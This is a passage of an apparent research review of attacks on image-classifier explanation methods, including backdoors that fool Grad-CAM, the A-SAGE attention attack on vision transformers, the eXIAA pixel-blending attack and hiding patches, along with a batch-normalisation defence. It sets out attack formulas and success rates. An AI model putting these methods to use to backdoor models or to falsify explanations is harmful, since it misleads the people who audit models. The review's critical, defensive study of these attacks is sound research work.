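A backdoored model behaves normally until a photo contains a trigger, such as a small square. The attacker needs access to both the model and the photo. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, proposed a defence against three backdoor attacks that other researchers had introduced in 2023:

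| Attack | Answer when the trigger is present | Explanation when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fooling | Stays correct | Changes to one the attacker chose |
| Red herring | Changes to one the attacker chose | Changes to one the attacker chose |
| Full disguise | Changes to one the attacker chose | Stays like the original |

The defence targets batch normalisation. In these layers, the network rescales each channel using an average and a spread stored during training, then applies a learned scale and shift. Kadir and colleagues found that an attacker's retraining leaves traces in the learned scale and shift. They discard these two parameters when they use the model and normalise each channel with statistics from the current batch:

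$$\hat{X}_c = \frac{X_c - \mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of channel $c$ over all positions and photos in the batch, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. No retraining is necessary, but the defence works best on batches of more than five photos.

For example, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos in ten categories, the red herring attack on Grad-CAM produced the attacker's answer 100% of the time. The defence cut this to 1% and restored the correct answer on 84% of the photos with a trigger. It also reduced the mean squared error of the heatmaps from 0.35 to 0.04.

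The paper claims that attack success fell by about 99% overall. This matches the results for Grad-CAM and a related method, Relevance-CAM, where it fell by 99.5% on average. If we include the attacks on plain gradient maps, the average drop over all 18 tests that count wrong answers is about 95%. In the worst of these tests, on traffic signs, the attack still succeeded 57% of the time.

An attacker could also supply a network without batch normalisation. The red herring and full disguise attacks succeeded every time on such networks, and Kadir and colleagues leave defending these networks to future work.

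### Vision transformers

For each block of the photo, a vision transformer computes attention weights, which sum to 1 and set how much information the block takes from each of the others. Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind’s Eye*, attacked these networks with faint noise, limited to 16/255 per pixel. Their attack, A-SAGE, minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{relevance}}$$

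The classification term lowers the score of the correct answer. The attention term spreads the attention weights $a_j$ across the blocks by raising their entropy, $-\sum_j a_j \log_2 a_j$. With four blocks, the entropy is 0 if one block gets all the attention and 2 if all four get equal shares.

The relevance term uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a class score back through the network and divides it among the parts of the image. The attacker finds the most relevant blocks in the clean photo. The term then lowers their relevance and raises that of the other blocks.

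Zheng and colleagues made the noise using one transformer, CaiT-S, and tested it on other networks. It made ViT-B, another transformer, misclassify 79.4% of 1,000 photos, and ResNet-50 misclassify 49.7%. These rates count every misclassification as a success, even if the explanation is unchanged or makes no sense.

Most of these errors may not depend on the explanation terms. In a test with a different source network, the classification term alone fooled other transformers 75.97% of the time on average, and the full attack 83.01%. For convolutional networks, the rates were 30.62% and 39.90%.

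The paper also claims, on much weaker evidence, that the attack creates coherent false explanations that justify the wrong answer. On the networks used to make the noise, the relevance maps before and after the attack had a cosine similarity close to zero. This shows that the maps changed, but not that the new maps are coherent, because random maps could also score near zero.

The other evidence is a set of example pictures. In one, ViT-B labels an espresso "eggnog" and its attention moves to the froth. The froth may well have led the network to predict "eggnog", and if so, the new map is accurate. The attack also computes relevance for the correct class, so the relevance term isn't designed to justify "eggnog".

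### Changing only the explanation

eXIAA (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) aims to change an image's explanation but not its predicted class, like the faint noise of Ghorbani and colleagues. It is designed for an attacker who can get the network's predictions and explanations but can't see its weights or gradients.

Suppose the classifier labels a photo "dog" and ranks "cat" second. The attacker picks the cat photo that the classifier is most confident about and asks for its explanation. They then take the pixel values that the explanation marks as most important and blend them faintly into the dog photo:

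$$\hat{x} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\bar{x}$$

Here $x$ is the dog photo, $\bar{x}$ is the cat photo and $\alpha$ is the strength of the blend. All other pixel values stay the same.

The researchers tested saliency maps (plain gradient maps), integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which compares the photo with a set of reference images. To measure how much an explanation changed, they added up the absolute changes and divided by the original explanation's total. The result can exceed 100% because importance can disappear in one place and appear in another.

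In the results below, for DeepLIFT SHAP, $\alpha$ is 0.06 and the attacker blends in the top 20% of the pixel values that the explanation counts in favour of the second-ranked class:

| Network | Change to image | Change in explanation | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | eXIAA | 66.9% | 3.18 points |
| ResNet-18 | Random noise | 58.1% | 1.30 points |
| ViT-B16 | eXIAA | 129.3% | 3.27 points |
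| ViT-B16 | Random noise | 68.7% | 0.68 points |

eXIAA changes the explanations more than random noise here, especially on the transformer, but it also affects the prediction more. If we choose settings with a similar effect on confidence, the advantage disappears. On ViT-B16, for instance, stronger noise ($\alpha = 0.12$) changed the explanation by 99.3% and confidence by 1.42 points, while weaker blending ($\alpha = 0.03$) changed them by 88.6% and 1.44 points. The stronger noise may be easier to see, however.

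Pesce and colleagues have shown that an attacker can disrupt these explanations without using the network's gradients. The case for choosing pixels from a rival category is less convincing, because random noise already has a large effect.

### Which results apply to patches

Piland and colleagues tested DiffGradCAM only on retrained networks. Its average-rival version would probably do little to defend ResNet-34 or DenseNet-121 against hiding patches. These networks' channel weights don't depend on the photo, and the close match between DiffGradCAM and Grad-CAM on clean photos suggests that the two methods use almost the same weights. They should then give almost the same heatmap for a photo with a patch, so a patch hidden from one would usually be hidden from the other.

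Subtracting a rival class's contribution at each location could expose a patch that works by lowering that class's score. Suppose a patch adds nothing to "soccer ball" but lowers "bulldog" by 4 in its own cell, while the rest of the photo adds 2 to "soccer ball" and 4 to "bulldog". The difference is 0 − (−4) = 4 at the patch and 2 − 4 = −2 elsewhere, so clipping negative values to zero leaves heat only on the patch.

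With 1,000 categories, the average-rival version would weaken this effect, because "bulldog" would be only one of 999 rivals. The highest-rival version would show it fully only if "bulldog" still ranked second after the attack. Testing both versions on existing hiding patches would be straightforward.

The success rates of Heo and colleagues don't carry over to patches, because retraining, unlike a patch, can change the channel weights directly. But their finding that the network kept using the same regions shows that a Grad-CAM heatmap can become misleading without a change in the network's reasoning, which is harder to establish with a patch.

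A backdoor trigger can look like an adversarial patch, but it works only because the attacker has already altered the model. In the hiding-patch experiments, the model is unaltered, so there are no corrupted parameters to discard. GAIN_ext has no batch normalisation to change. On VGG19-BN, changing the normalisation might break a patch optimised for the original network, but a white-box attacker could optimise a new patch for the changed network.

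A-SAGE shows that noise designed on one transformer can cause errors in others, but it doesn't establish whether a small patch could also control a transformer's Grad-CAM heatmap. eXIAA is less similar to the patch attack, since it aims to keep the classifier's answer unchanged and its tests don't include Grad-CAM. It suggests that a service that publishes explanations with its answers may give attackers useful information, even if it keeps its model's weights secret.
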